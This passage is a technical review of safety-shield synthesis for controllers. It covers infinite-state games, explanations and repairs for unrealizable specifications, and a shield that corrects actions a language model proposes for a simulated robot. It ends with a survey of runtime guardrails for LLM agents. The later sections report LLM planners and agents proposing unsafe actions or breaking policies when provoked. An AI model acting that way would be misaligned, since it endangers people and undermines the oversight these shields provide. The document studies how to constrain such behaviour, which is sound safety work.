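This is true of each update but too strong as a claim about the language. If x = 50 and i = 3, both updates in Maderbacher's example are safe, so a shield based on the winning region could accept either 47 or 53. It would reject 48, which is equally safe, because neither update produces it. The number of acceptable values cannot exceed the number of updates in the specification. That may be enough for an agent that chooses among a few discrete actions, but not for one that can output any number in a range.

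An engineer can avoid even this limit by passing the agent's proposal p to the program as an input. Predicates may compare an input with a cell, and updates may copy an input into a cell, so the velocity rule becomes:

- if |p − v| ≤ 30, then v := p;
- otherwise, v := v.

This program is a post-shield that accepts all 61 permitted integers. But the engineer had to hand-write the test for accepting a proposal. For a rule that requires looking ahead, such as braking in time to avoid a wall, the test would have to describe the winning region, which the synthesis algorithm was supposed to find.

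LTL modulo theories needs no such construction. When the controller makes the literal |v − ◁v| ≤ 30 true, a controller shield can accept any velocity that is within 30 units of the previous one and satisfies the other literals. The strategy must win for every previous value consistent with the assumptions, so it can continue from any permitted velocity the agent picks. This supports the central argument of Rodríguez and colleagues, although they did not build or test a shield with fetch in this paper.

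### Solving infinite games directly

Other methods work directly on the infinite game, using formulas to represent infinite sets of states. In *Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games (Full Version)*, Heim and Dimitrova (2026) describe a game by a finite set of locations, numerical variables and transition formulas that relate the present values to the next ones. The system may choose any next values that satisfy the formula, so the method can handle a rule such as |v′ − v| ≤ 30. In a safety game, a shield could accept any proposal that satisfies the transition formula and leads to a state in the winning region.

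The main operation is the backward computation from the first section, whose result is called an *attractor*. In an infinite game, this computation may never end. Suppose a vehicle is d metres from a wall and moves v metres per step, and v can fall by at most 1 per step. The vehicle will hit the wall if d < v − 1, or if d < (v − 1) + (v − 2), and so on. The computation ends after about 30 rounds if the top speed is 30, but it never ends if there is no top speed. In that case, the vehicle is safe exactly when d ≥ v(v − 1)/2, and no formula of linear arithmetic can express this condition.

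In other games the final set is simple, but the algorithm would need infinitely many steps to compute it. If the system wants to reach y ≤ 0 and can lower y by 1 per step, the backward computation yields y ≤ 0, y ≤ 1, y ≤ 2 and so on. An *acceleration lemma* replaces this sequence with the argument that a player who can keep lowering an integer will eventually bring it to 0 or below, whatever its initial value. The algorithm can then add every integer y at once.

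Heim and Dimitrova build complicated lemmas from simple ones. Each lemma specifies the starting states, the target, which steps make progress and which at least preserve it. For y, a step makes progress if y falls and preserves progress if y does not rise. A player who makes progress infinitely often and never loses any in between must reach the target.

One of Heim and Dimitrova's examples has two integers, x and y, and the system must bring y to 0 or below. At each step, the environment chooses an integer i and a truth value b. If x ≤ 0 or b is true, the system can lower y by 1, but x then becomes i. Otherwise, the system can lower x and keep y unchanged. The environment can raise x any number of times, but y falls by 1 each time. The combined lemma therefore counts a step as progress if y falls, or if y stays the same and x falls. Heim and Dimitrova say current tools fail on this game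 because there are too many possible arguments and strategies to search.

They also reuse lemmas. In an extended version of the game, a counter c must stay at or above −200 forever, and the algorithm needs the same argument for c ≥ −200, c ≥ −199 and so on, up to c ≥ 0. A summary that treats the bound as a parameter reduces each of the remaining 200 computations to a single step.

Heim and Dimitrova's earlier paper, *Translation of Temporal Logic for Efficient Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis (Full Version)* (2024), connected such games to a temporal logic that extends temporal stream logic with constraints on the next values of variables. This logic is not limited to updates, so the objection about post-shields does not apply. According to Rodríguez and colleagues, however, it cannot refer directly to earlier environment inputs, and the published implementation covers only the version with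 updates.

### Liveness and parameters

Abstraction-refinement methods have particular trouble with goals that take an unknown number of steps to reach. *Full LTL Synthesis over Infinite-State Arenas* (Azzopardi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an elevator in a building with no limit on the number of floors. The environment chooses a target floor and closes the door, and the controller then moves the elevator up or down or keeps it where it is. The elevator must reach its target infinitely often and never move with the door open. The controller may assume that the door keeps opening and closing.

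In the Boolean abstraction, the elevator can go up forever and remain below its target. Ordinary refinement rules this out for a target one floor away, then for a target two floors away, and so on without end. Azzopardi and colleagues instead extract the loop "while the floor is below the target, go up one floor" from the environment's strategy. Existing techniques for programs can prove that this loop terminates, so the algorithm adds a constraint to the abstraction that any run of the loop must eventually leave it. It adds the same kind of constraint for the downward loop and then finds a controller. The algorithm can also add such constraints in advance. If the controller can keep lowering a quantity and the environment cannot keep raising it again, the quantity must eventually fall below any given bound.

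In *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis*, Maderbacher and Bloem (2025) ask for one program that works for every value of a parameter. In their example, a robot moves along a track between two stations, *min* and *max*. Wind can push it one position in either direction, but never blows in only one direction forever. The robot must visit both stations infinitely often, for any track with at least one position between them.

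Maderbacher and Bloem's method first synthesizes programs for a few small tracks and compares them. Where the programs differ only in a constant, such as 5 in one and 8 in another, it looks for an expression using *min* and *max* that yields both. It also generalizes the proofs of correctness and checks whether the general proof fits the general program for all parameter values. If not, it adds a track on which the proof fails and starts again. In LTL modulo theories, a parameter p is an input with the assumption "always next p = ◁p", so this problem is a special case of synthesis with fetch. Maderbacher and Bloem report that their method performs much better on parameterized problems than existing general methods. Their problem is also undecidable, even when every individual track gives a decidable one, so the loop may not terminate. The method covers only specifications that restrict individual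 steps and require certain conditions to hold infinitely often whenever certain assumptions do.

### Solver results

Rodríguez and colleagues compared CEGRES with tools for temporal stream logic modulo theories on 51 specifications over the integers, with limits of 20 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory. The counts below come from their table of individual results.

| Tool | Method | Solved |
|---|---|---|
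| tslmt2rpg with monitors | translation into an infinite game, with acceleration | 39 |
| CEGRES | reactive tautologies | 19 |
| Raboniel | Maderbacher and Bloem's abstraction refinement | 17 |
| tslmt2rpg without monitors | translation into an infinite game, with acceleration | 13 |
| Temos | abstraction refinement with facts about simple loops | 0 |

A monitor here is an extra component that tracks facts about the data while the tool translates the formula. The specifications came from the paper that introduced tslmt2rpg, so they may favour that tool. CEGRES was often slower where several tools succeeded. It took 394 seconds on a task called Box, while the other tools that solved it took between 1 and 33 seconds. But CEGRES also solved three specifications that no other tool solved, one of them in one second.

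A second test used specifications that compare values across time in ways that updates cannot express. CEGRES solved ten of these in 1 to 63 seconds. Rodríguez and colleagues had made them by adding such comparisons to existing benchmarks and randomly deleting other parts, so the times are a poor measure of how difficult the original benchmarks are. They also designed five problems that are realizable only if the algorithm accounts for the environment's dynamics. These took 1 to 84 seconds, or at most 2 seconds with tautologies supplied by hand.

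Their comparison omits the tool by Azzopardi and colleagues, who ran a separate evaluation on problems in linear integer arithmetic. There, it synthesized almost twice as many controllers and counterstrategies as the best earlier tool. When the task was only to decide realizability, its lead was much smaller. It solved slightly more problems than the next-best tool, though in a third of the time. Some tools can therefore establish that a controller exists without being able to construct it, but a shield requires the constructed controller.

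## Explaining and repairing specifications that admit no shield, 2025 to 2026

An engineer repairing an unrealizable specification, one for which no shield exists, has to know how the environment can force a violation. A synthesis tool can compute the environment's winning strategy as an automaton, but such automata quickly become unreadable. In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez and colleagues show one that is too large to follow even though its specification has only two rules. They propose searching for a short sequence of inputs that leads to a violation however the system responds.

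### Unrolling the specification

The search looks only at the first k steps. It gives every variable a separate copy for each step, so x⁰ and x¹ are the inputs at steps 0 and 1, and asks a solver whether this formula is true:

∃x⁰, …, xᵏ⁻¹ ∀y⁰, …, yᵏ⁻¹ ¬(φ₀ ∧ … ∧ φₖ₋₁)

Here φᵢ is what the specification requires at step i. Requirements on step k or later count as satisfied. The search starts with k = 1 and increases k by one whenever the formula is false, so the first explanation it finds is as short as possible.

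Consider the integer specification that requires y > 1 after an input below 2, and y < x whenever the input is at least 2. For k = 1, the first rule concerns a step outside the window, which leaves

∃x⁰ ∀y⁰ ¬(x⁰ ≥ 2 → y⁰ < x⁰)

This is false, because the system can answer any input with y⁰ = x⁰ − 1. For k = 2, the environment needs inputs for which no outputs satisfy all of these conditions:

- x⁰ < 2 → y¹ > 1
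- x⁰ ≥ 2 → y⁰ < x⁰
- x¹ ≥ 2 → y¹ < x¹

If x⁰ ≥ 2, no obligation carries over to the second step, and the system can answer each input x with x − 1. If both inputs are below 2, y¹ = 2 is enough. If x⁰ < 2 and x¹ ≥ 2, the system needs an integer y¹ with 1 < y¹ < x¹, which exists unless x¹ = 2. The environment therefore wins in two steps exactly when it plays a number below 2 and then 2. The solver returns one such pair, such as x⁰ = 1 and x¹ = 2.

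The engineer can also ask for a particular kind of witness. For example, a preference for small changes between inputs selects 1 and 2 over 0 and 2. This matters for physical systems, because an environment that can win only through abrupt jumps may not be realistic.

The paper's pseudocode puts the negation in the wrong place. As printed, it searches for inputs to which some response is wrong, so it would report x = 2 as a one-step explanation merely because responding with 5 would be wrong. The formula above, from the paper's definition, is correct.

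### Explanations that depend on the system's outputs

An *unconditional* explanation is a fixed sequence of inputs. It must defeat even a system that knows all the inputs in advance, because the formula quantifies over the outputs last. Some unrealizable specifications therefore have no unconditional explanation, such as "always (*out* ↔ next *in*)" from the first section, which a system could satisfy if it knew the next input.

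A *conditional* explanation lets the environment react. Its formula alternates the quantifiers:

∃x⁰ ∀y⁰ ∃x¹ ∀y¹ … ∃xᵏ⁻¹ ∀yᵏ⁻¹ ¬(φ₀ ∧ … ∧ φₖ₋₁)

The result is a number for the first input and Skolem functions for the later ones, which compute each input from the outputs so far. Rodríguez and colleagues give an example with four rules over the integers:

- if x < 5, then y > 9 three steps later;
- if 5 ≤ x < 10, then the next y must be above 9 if y is negative now, and at most 9 otherwise;
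- if 10 ≤ x ≤ 15, then y < x;
- if x > 15, then y > x.

The shortest unconditional explanation takes four steps. The environment plays a number below 5 at step 0 and 10 at step 3, so the last output must be above 9 and below 10. A conditional explanation needs only two steps. The environment plays 7 and looks at the answer. If y⁰ is negative, the next output must exceed 9, and the environment plays 10. If y⁰ is zero or more, the next output may be at most 9, and the environment plays 18. (The paper prints a function that switches at 5 instead of 0, which would let the system escape with y⁰ = 3.)

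Rodríguez and colleagues rate explanations by their length and by how often the environment has to look at earlier outputs, and lower is better for both. Neither of these two explanations ranks above the other, because one is shorter and the other looks at earlier outputs less often. An engineer can use both, because they expose different conflicts. If the engineer deletes the first rule, the unconditional explanation no longer applies, but the environment still wins with the conditional one.

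### Soundness, completeness and the bound

Both searches are sound for safety specifications. Since the formula treats unfinished obligations as satisfied, any violation it finds is a real one.

The unconditional search is incomplete, since it can find nothing for k steps even when the environment can win within k steps by reacting. The conditional search is complete up to k, so if it finds nothing, the environment cannot force a violation within k steps. Every unrealizable safety specification in the fetch-free fragment has a conditional explanation for some k, because the translated game is finite and the backward computation ends after a finite number of rounds. But the theorem gives no practical value for k. A search that finds nothing up to its maximum depth therefore does not establish whether the specification is realizable, although the paper's pseudocode returns "unreal" in that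 case.

There are two ways to solve the formulas. The direct encoding passes the arithmetic formula to an SMT solver that supports quantifiers. It needs no preparation and can find correct explanations even in undecidable theories such as integer arithmetic with multiplication, but the solver may never finish. Conditional explanations add quantifier alternations, which can make the question undecidable even in a theory suitable for Boolean abstraction.

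The other encoding first applies Boolean abstraction and then unrolls the translated specification. This gives a quantified Boolean formula (QBF), a propositional formula whose variables have quantifiers. QBF solvers always terminate. Solving the formula gives a sequence of reactions, here the one for x ≤ 1 followed by the one for x = 2. An SMT solver then finds a number for each reaction. Rodríguez and colleagues prove that an explanation of length k exists for the original specification exactly when one exists for the translation.

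The method covers only specifications without fetch. The direct encoding could probably handle fetch too, since ◁x at step i is the copy xⁱ⁻¹. Explanations would still be sound, but with infinitely many possible moves, there might be no single k within which the environment always wins. Rodríguez and colleagues leave logics that carry data across time to future work.

### A drone in the wind

In the case study, a simulated drone has to fly past four circular danger zones, with at most one of any five consecutive steps inside a zone. The specification for its shield is unrealizable, and the search finds both unconditional and conditional explanations. In the unconditional one, the wind pushes the drone into an obstacle whatever the drone does. In the conditional one, the drone recovers from a gust, but a stronger gust from the opposite direction then causes the collision.

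The first attack seems to work because the simulator's wind can move the drone further than the drone's acceleration can. In one step, acceleration changes each coordinate by at most 0.5, while the wind can change it by 0.6, so a steady wind at full strength makes the drone drift at least 0.1 per step. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that the turbulence in the specification is too strong. From the conditional explanation, they also conclude that the specification allows unrealistically sudden changes of wind direction. They show the two attacks only as drawings and do not build a shield for a corrected specification, so the case study illustrates how an engineer might use the explanations but does not test whether the resulting repairs work.

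### Running times

Rodríguez and colleagues tested scaling on eight industrial specifications, each in two versions, one with an explanation of the required length and one without. They tested windows of up to 100 steps because a specification with one deadline of 0.2 seconds and another of 20 seconds needs a window that long.

| Search | Steps | QBF encoding, without translation | Direct encoding |
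|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 10 | 0.01–0.03 s | 0.26–0.44 s |
| Unconditional | 50 | 0.36–0.61 s | 0.52–0.88 s |
| Unconditional | 100 | 8.0–13.6 s | 11.4–19.4 s |
| Conditional | 10 | 16 of 16 solved | 11 of 16 solved |
| Conditional | 20 | 8 of 16 solved | 3 of 16 solved |

Conditional searches took hundreds of seconds or more. At 0.2 seconds per step, a 20-step search covers only the next four seconds, so conditional explanations are currently practical only for conflicts that appear quickly.

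The comparison between the encodings is less reliable than it appears in the table. The paper gives 3 to 7 seconds for the translation, which would make the two encodings about equally fast at 100 steps and the direct one faster below that. But for six of the specifications, these times match those of the synthesis tool Strix in the 2023 experiments. The translation itself took far longer for some of them, about three hours for the train. The direct encoding's times are also suspiciously regular. In all 16 cases, the time for 50 steps is exactly twice the time for 10, and in 14 cases the time for 100 steps is exactly 44 times as long. Separate measurements are unlikely to agree so closely, so the figures are best read as rough estimates.

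### Adding assumptions about the environment

If an explanation relies on inputs that cannot occur in practice, the engineer can exclude them with an assumption. In the integer example, it is enough to assume that the input 2 never directly follows an input below 2:

always (x < 2 → next x ≠ 2)

The system can then output 2 after every input below 2, because the current input is either below 2 again or at least 3. For the drone, the engineer could assume that the wind never exceeds 0.4, which is less than the drone can counteract. Assuming that the wind never reverses direction between steps also fits the fetch-free fragment, because this depends only on the sign of the wind. A limit on how much the wind's strength changes needs the fetch operator, and therefore a method such as CEGRES from the previous section.

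The shield then guarantees the rules only in environments that satisfy the assumption. The specification becomes "if the assumption holds, then the rules hold", and a single input that violates the assumption makes this statement true whatever the system does afterwards. The synthesis algorithm therefore does not have to produce a shield that handles that case. A false assumption can also conceal a problem, since an assumption that no environment could satisfy would make every specification realizable.

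### Maximum realizability

If the troublesome inputs can really occur, the rules themselves have to give way. The engineer can weaken a rule by hand, for example from y < x to y ≤ x. Or the engineer can mark some rules as less important and have an algorithm satisfy them as far as possible. Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu (2018) developed this second approach for propositional specifications in *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*. The system must satisfy the hard rules. The soft rules have the form "always φ", where φ is a safety formula, and the algorithm distinguishes four levels of satisfaction:

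1. φ always holds.
2. φ fails only finitely many times in every run.
3. φ holds infinitely often in every run, but may also fail infinitely often.
4. In some run, φ fails at every step from some point on.

In one example, a robot guides visitors through a museum. Its hard rule is to visit a special exhibition again and again, and its soft rule is never to enter the staff office. The key to the exhibition is in the office, so the robot cannot satisfy both rules. It reaches the second level if it enters the office once, but only the third if it keeps returning there.

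For several soft rules, the algorithm first maximizes the number that reach at least the third level, then the number that reach at least the second, and finally the number that always hold. Suppose the robot should neither enter an occupied passage nor use the library, the only way around the passage. Under this ordering, breaking each rule now and then is better than following one strictly and eventually breaking the other at every step. The engineer can reverse the order of these criteria if following one rule strictly matters more.

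Dimitrova and colleagues limit the number of controller states and express the problem as a MaxSAT instance. A MaxSAT solver satisfies all hard clauses of a propositional formula and maximizes the total weight of the soft clauses it satisfies. The best achievable level of satisfaction corresponds to a weaker LTL formula, which tells the engineer what the controller guarantees.

This approach should carry over to arithmetic, because Boolean abstraction preserves the truth value of every rule at every step. In the integer example, suppose the rule about the next output is hard and y < x is soft. The environment can force a violation of the soft rule at every 2 by playing 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on. It can never force two violations in a row, because each violation must follow an input below 2, when the soft rule requires nothing. The best achievable level is therefore the third.

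The engineer gives up the guarantee that a soft rule holds at every step. Even the second level sets no limit on how many violations occur or when they stop. That may be acceptable for a robot in an office or for a power network that has to switch off less important consumers, but a rule against collisions has to be hard. If the hard rules contradict each other, the method returns no controller. It also does not directly provide a region shield, because the second and third levels are liveness properties, though a controller shield is still possible.

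Two methods for finite runs instead choose which whole rules to keep. *Multi-Property Synthesis* (2026) uses a single backward computation to find which sets of rules the system can guarantee together. In a finite version of the integer example, there would be two largest sets, each containing one of the two rules. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) also lets the strategy use the environment's observed behaviour to satisfy more rules when the environment is not hostile. Rules outside the chosen set are not guaranteed. Both methods are propositional.

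### Repair while the system runs

Assumptions can also turn out to be wrong after deployment. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, present a shield that changes its own specification when this happens. GR(1) is a fragment of LTL in which assumptions and guarantees consist of initial conditions, rules about single transitions, and conditions that must hold infinitely often. Synthesis takes much less computation for GR(1) than for full LTL, but all its variables are propositions.

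The main example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run at the step after high water is detected. It must be off at the step after methane is detected, because running it could cause an explosion. The specification is realizable only because the engineer assumed that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, one rule requires the pump to run and the other forbids it, and the original shield's behaviour is undefined.

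A monitor watches for violated assumptions. When it finds one, the program pauses the agent and repairs the specification:

1. A learning program that works with logical rules weakens the assumptions until they permit what has just happened.
2. A synthesis tool checks whether the specification is still realizable. If so, it builds a new shield.
3. Otherwise, the tool computes a strategy with which the environment wins, and the learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees until a shield exists.

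In the mine, the weakened rule requires the pump to run after high water only if there is no methane. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the new specification is realizable, that its assumptions permit everything the old ones did, and that every run satisfying the old guarantees also satisfies the new ones. A repair can therefore only weaken a guarantee, not replace it with an unrelated one.

They also want high water always to recede eventually. This goal was unrealizable at first, because methane could remain forever and keep the pump off, so they added the assumption that two-step periods without methane keep recurring. The shield keeps the goal reachable but does not force the agent to pursue it.

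In the test, methane and high water occurred together only after training. The agent with the adaptive shield satisfied the repaired rules in every run, with an average reward of −765. A fixed controller built from the repaired rules also satisfied them, but its reward was lower, at −1,018. An agent whose shield kept the original rules, and allowed any action when those rules contradicted each other, received −747 but failed in every run. In a second test, based on the game Seaquest, the submarine began to lose oxygen twice as fast below a certain level. The repair kept the rule that oxygen must never run out, but no longer required the submarine to reach some of the depths.

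The perfect success rates measure compliance with the repaired rules. In the mine, the original specification protected against both flooding and explosion, but after the repair the pump may stay off while the water rises. Putting explosion prevention ahead of flood prevention is sensible, but the theorem does not guarantee it, because a repair that let the pump run in methane would also count as a weakening. To guarantee it, an engineer would have to state in advance which guarantees the program may not change, and accept that some situations would then have no repair.

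The pause for repair is also a problem for physical systems. Georgescu and colleagues note that the exchange between the learning program and the synthesis tool can become slow when specifications are large or repairs are frequent. A mine, for example, keeps filling with water while the program searches for a new rule.

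## A shield around a language model that steers a robot, 2026

A legged robot's controller must issue a new action many times per second, so it has even less time than a mine pump to wait for a repaired rule. *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) builds a shield for such a robot in simulation. A large language model, a neural network that produces text, supplies the robot's actions instead of a policy trained for the task. The model translates a user's commands, such as "Trot slowly and turn left", into actions. It must produce an action even for "Let's dance like a kangaroo".

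The project builds on SayTap, a 2023 system that steers a real four-legged robot through language. The shield enforces the safety rules and leaves all other decisions to the language model. Rodríguez and Sánchez could in principle have synthesized the robot's whole controller from a specification, but they decided against it because a small finite model cannot faithfully describe terrain, ground contact and sensor errors, and because aims such as finding an efficient path are hard to express as temporal rules.

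### Actions and sensor readings as bitvectors

A bitvector of width k is a row of k bits. The theory of fixed-width bitvectors treats the row as a whole number from 0 to 2ᵏ − 1. It provides arithmetic, comparisons, and operations that extract or combine individual bits. An action of the robot has 17 bits:

- four for the feet that touch the ground now, and four for those that touch it next;
- two for the gait (walk, trot, pace or gallop);
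- four for a speed level from 0 to 15;
- one each for turning left or right, crouching and jumping.

The single bit for turning leaves no value for moving straight ahead, so the printed layout may be incomplete. The environment's word has 20 bits, which encode the terrain type, the slope, the distance to an obstacle, the wind, the battery level and whether something has disturbed the robot.

Rodríguez and Sánchez call the resulting logic LTL modulo bitvectors. Its literals are constraints on parts of these words, and their examples include the following rules:

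- On slippery terrain, the speed is at most 3 and the gait is not a gallop.
- On slopes above 8, the gait is not a gallop.
- If the battery level is below 2, the robot does not jump.
- After a disturbance, the robot eventually walks.
- After a speed above 10, the robot slows to 5 or less.

They also list an assumption about the environment, that the slope changes by at most 2 per step.

Bitvector arithmetic wraps around, so an engineer has to write such limits carefully. The slope has five bits, so its values run from 0 to 31. Plain subtraction makes a fall from 5 to 3 look like a large change (3 − 5 = 30) and a jump from 31 to 0 look like a small one (0 − 31 = 1).

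### Finite, but too large to write out

Synthesis for this logic is decidable because every variable has finitely many values. An algorithm can replace "there exists a speed" with a list of 16 cases and treat any other quantifier the same way, so every question of the form ∃\*∀\* has a computable answer. Synthesis remains decidable with comparisons to earlier values, because a finite game can store the complete previous words in its state. The undecidability proof for the fetch operator does not apply here because it needs unbounded counters.

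An engineer could also turn each of the 37 bits into a proposition and use an ordinary LTL tool. Rodríguez and Sánchez reject this approach because they consider it neither scalable nor readable. If s₃ to s₀ are the bits of the speed, from highest to lowest, the constraint "speed ≤ 10" becomes "s₃ is false, or s₂ is false and s₁ and s₀ are not both true". The 37 bits also allow about 137 billion combinations of environment word and action. The five example rules contain only ten literals, which have at most 1,024 combinations of truth values.

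Their tool, ShieldBit, uses the counterexample-guided algorithm CEGRES. It calls Z3 to solve bitvector queries and Strix to solve the propositional game. Solvers such as Z3 often translate bitvectors into propositions internally, but here they do so only for small queries, not the whole game. Rodríguez and Sánchez do not report the full specification, the synthesis time or the number of states in the shield. They also do not compare ShieldBit with a propositional encoding, so the claim about scalability remains untested for this robot.

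### One command from start to finish

Rodríguez and Sánchez give the command "Gallop forward quickly" as an example. Suppose the robot is on slippery ground.

1. A translation model receives the command, a description of the 17 bits and several worked examples. It is an instance of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial language model from Anthropic. It might propose a gallop at speed 12. An ordinary program then checks the fields and packs them into a bitvector.
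2. The shield reads this action and the environment's word, and looks up the combination in a table. The proposal breaks both parts of the rule for slippery terrain.
3. A precomputed Skolem function returns a replacement, such as a trot at speed 3. The robot carries it out, and the shield updates its state.
4. A second instance of Claude receives the command, both actions and the rule that caused the correction. It explains to the user that a fast gallop on slippery ground could make the robot unstable.

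In another version, a third instance of Claude acts as a planner and writes the commands itself. The explanations can go back to the planner so it can avoid similar proposals.

The shield checks the action but not whether the model translated the command correctly. If the model turns "Trot slowly and turn left" into a slow trot to the right, no listed rule forbids the result, and the robot goes the wrong way. Nothing checks the explanations either, so a fluent one may give the wrong reason for a correction.

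A correction must also keep the fields consistent. In a trot, diagonal pairs of feet touch the ground together. If the shield changes the gait from gallop to trot but leaves the eight bits for the feet unchanged, the foot pattern will not match the gait. An engineer can prevent this with a rule that links the gait to the foot patterns, but the examples do not include one.

### How the shield handles "eventually"

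The rule that the robot eventually walks after a disturbance is a liveness property. Whether the shield enforces it depends on which proposals it accepts, and Rodríguez and Sánchez describe this in two ways. In their general architecture, the shield accepts any action that leads to a safe state, so, like a region shield, it cannot enforce liveness.

Their implementation instead synthesizes a single controller and uses its output when an action must be corrected. This would enforce the rule if it worked like the controller shield of 2024, which compares each proposed action with the controller's choice. But such a shield sometimes replaces harmless actions, contrary to the stated aim of changing an action only if necessary.

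An engineer can avoid the problem by adding a deadline, which turns the rule into a safety property. A limit of 50 steps, for example, would give the robot one second to start walking.

### Violations in the simulator

Rodríguez and Sánchez simulated four robots that differ in stability, maximum speed and permitted gait changes. Each robot completed 120 runs of 1,000 steps in each setting, and each run represents 20 seconds. The terrain changed at random about 50 times per run. The table shows the number of violations without the shield.

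| Simulated robot | Human commands | Planner | Planner with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor | 84 | 97 | 63 |
| Research | 102 | 118 | 74 |
| Heavy payload | 136 | 151 | 98 |
| Rough terrain | 173 | 194 | 121 |
| Total | 495 | 560 | 356 |

The shielded systems broke no rules. The unshielded systems broke a rule about once per run, mainly by moving too fast, using an unsuitable gait or failing to recover after becoming unstable. The planner did worse than the human commands, which Rodríguez and Sánchez attribute to its focus on completing the task.

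Correct synthesis implies zero violations of the enforced rules, so the 1.44 million shielded steps test the implementation, including the lookup table and the functions that compute corrections. They are good evidence against common programming errors, but they cannot confirm the liveness rules, because no finite run can violate a rule that something must eventually happen.

The experiments also do not include a simpler baseline. The example rules about slippery terrain, slopes and the battery each concern a single step, so a short list of hand-written conditions could enforce them. Synthesis becomes useful for rules that need memory, such as the rule that the robot must stop if it keeps slipping for several steps. Rodríguez and Sánchez mention this rule but do not count violations of each rule separately.

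In further runs, the translation model received odd commands such as "Show us how nervous you are". The robots performed 123 unsafe actions in 160,000 steps without the shield and none with it. The model never produced an invalid bitvector, but this is a weak test, since every combination of 17 bits has a meaning in the printed layout.

### The cost of the corrections

On the odd commands, the average speed fell from 10.95 without the shield to 7.08 with it. The reported intervention rate was 7.05 percent. If both speeds are levels from 0 to 15, replacing 7 percent of the actions can directly lower the average by at most 1.1. The rest of the drop may have occurred because the robots needed time to speed up again after a correction, or because the model proposed slower actions afterwards.

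The intervention rate is also hard to reconcile with the other results. If it is a share of steps, the shield made about 11,000 corrections, although the unshielded robots broke the rules only 123 times. In the planner's longer runs, the shield averaged 5.2 corrections per 10,000 steps, or 0.05 percent. Yet Rodríguez and Sánchez write that the rate for odd commands was only marginally higher than for ordinary ones. Unnecessary corrections by a controller shield or a different way of counting could explain part of the difference. There are no figures for completed tasks, so the effect on the robot's usefulness is unclear.

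In separate runs of 10,000 steps, feeding the explanations back to the planner reduced repeated unsafe proposals by 59 percent, from an average of 42 to 17 per robot. In the main experiment, the total fell 36 percent, from 560 to 356. The lower total presumably counts proposals before the shield corrected them, because without its corrections there would be nothing to explain. The explanations seem to help the planner, but the safety guarantee does not depend on them.

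### The 20-millisecond cycle

The shield took 0.095 milliseconds per step on average, well within the robot's control cycle of 20 milliseconds. This removes an important obstacle from 2024, when the partitioner alone took at least 10 milliseconds.

The reported time for the translation model, 3.58 milliseconds, is much harder to believe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs on remote servers, and sending a request over the network, processing the instructions and generating an answer normally takes far longer. The figure might be an average over many steps. For example, a one-second call averages 3.58 milliseconds per step if its action stays in force for about 280 steps. The experimenters may also have stored translations in advance. Rodríguez and Sánchez do not explain the figure, and they describe the operator as issuing a command at every step, although nobody can type 50 commands per second. Their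 total also leaves out the planner and the explanation model.

If an action remains in force for several seconds, the shield becomes more important, because only the shield can respond if the terrain changes during that time. The experiments would still not show that a language model can choose a new action every 20 milliseconds.

### Rules and falls

A robot that follows every rule can still fall. If it is running at speed 12 when the ground becomes slippery, the shield reduces the commanded speed to at most 3 within one step. A real robot cannot slow down that quickly, and sudden braking on a slippery surface may cause a fall. If an engineer adds a rule that the speed may drop by at most 2 levels per step, the shield has to keep the speed at 5 or below on all terrain, because the next step may be slippery.

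Rodríguez and Sánchez counted 104 "instability events" when robots without the shield were given the odd commands. This count is their closest measure of physical danger, but they don't report it for the shielded robots.

The slope in the simulator also changes by at most 2 per step, as assumed. Outdoors, a robot may step from flat ground onto a steep bank, and its sensors may register ice as rock. Rodríguez and Sánchez did not test the shield on hardware. They call the work a first step towards deployment and say they are preparing tests on a different robot, because SayTap's robot is not open source.

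### Other safeguards for language-model agents

Most other work in this area concerns software agents, which act by calling tools such as a booking system or a customer database. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses the language model GPT-4o to extract LTL rules from policy documents. While the agent runs, models determine which propositions are true, and a program checks the rules. The final decision is probabilistic. Each rule has a learned weight, and the safeguard allows an action if its estimated safety is not too far below that of doing nothing. An action that breaks a low-weight rule can therefore still go ahead.

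This lets the safeguard tolerate badly extracted rules, but it removes the guarantee even for the current step. In a test on six kinds of websites, agents followed the policies in 51 to 81 percent of successfully completed tasks with ShieldAgent and in 23 to 68 percent without it.

Agent-C, the system presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), gives a stronger guarantee. It checks rules such as "identify the customer before opening an order". Before each tool call, Z3 determines whether at least one continuation would satisfy all the rules. If Z3 does not find one, Agent-C rejects the call and has the model generate another. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in all retail tasks. Without it, the model followed them in 93 percent of ordinary tasks and 24 percent of tasks in which the user tried to provoke a violation.

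Agent-C checks that at least one continuation would satisfy the rules, but later inputs can make that continuation impossible. Suppose an agent must close every file it opens, and may close a file only after a supervisor approves. Agent-C allows the agent to open the file, because the supervisor might approve later. If the supervisor never does, the agent cannot close the file or finish without breaking the rules, and Agent-C ends the run with an error. A shield based on a winning region would require the approval before the agent opens the file. The problem cannot arise if all the rules only forbid certain calls until a condition holds, because the agent can always stop.

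Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, come closer to shield synthesis. They translate a company's manual into LTL and compute a game between the agent and its environment. The result marks unsafe tool calls and those that bring the agent closer to completing its task. But they define a call as safe if a compliant way to finish the task still exists, which does not ensure that the agent can finish regardless of what the tools return. In their travel example, no shield could ensure this without further assumptions, because the airline might reject every booking.

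MENTOR also leaves call arguments out of the game and checks them with an SMT solver when the agent proposes a call. If a manual requires a hotel and a flight for at most 1,000 euros in total, an expensive hotel may leave too little money for any flight. The game contains no prices, so it cannot rule out the hotel in advance. In LTL modulo theories, such constraints are part of the game, although a running total needs the fetch operator.

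*RoboGuard* takes a related approach for robots. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2026) describes how it adapts general safety rules to the robot's surroundings and then synthesizes a plan that follows the user's wishes as far as the rules allow. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) reports that RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that robots carried out from over 90 percent to under 2.5 percent.

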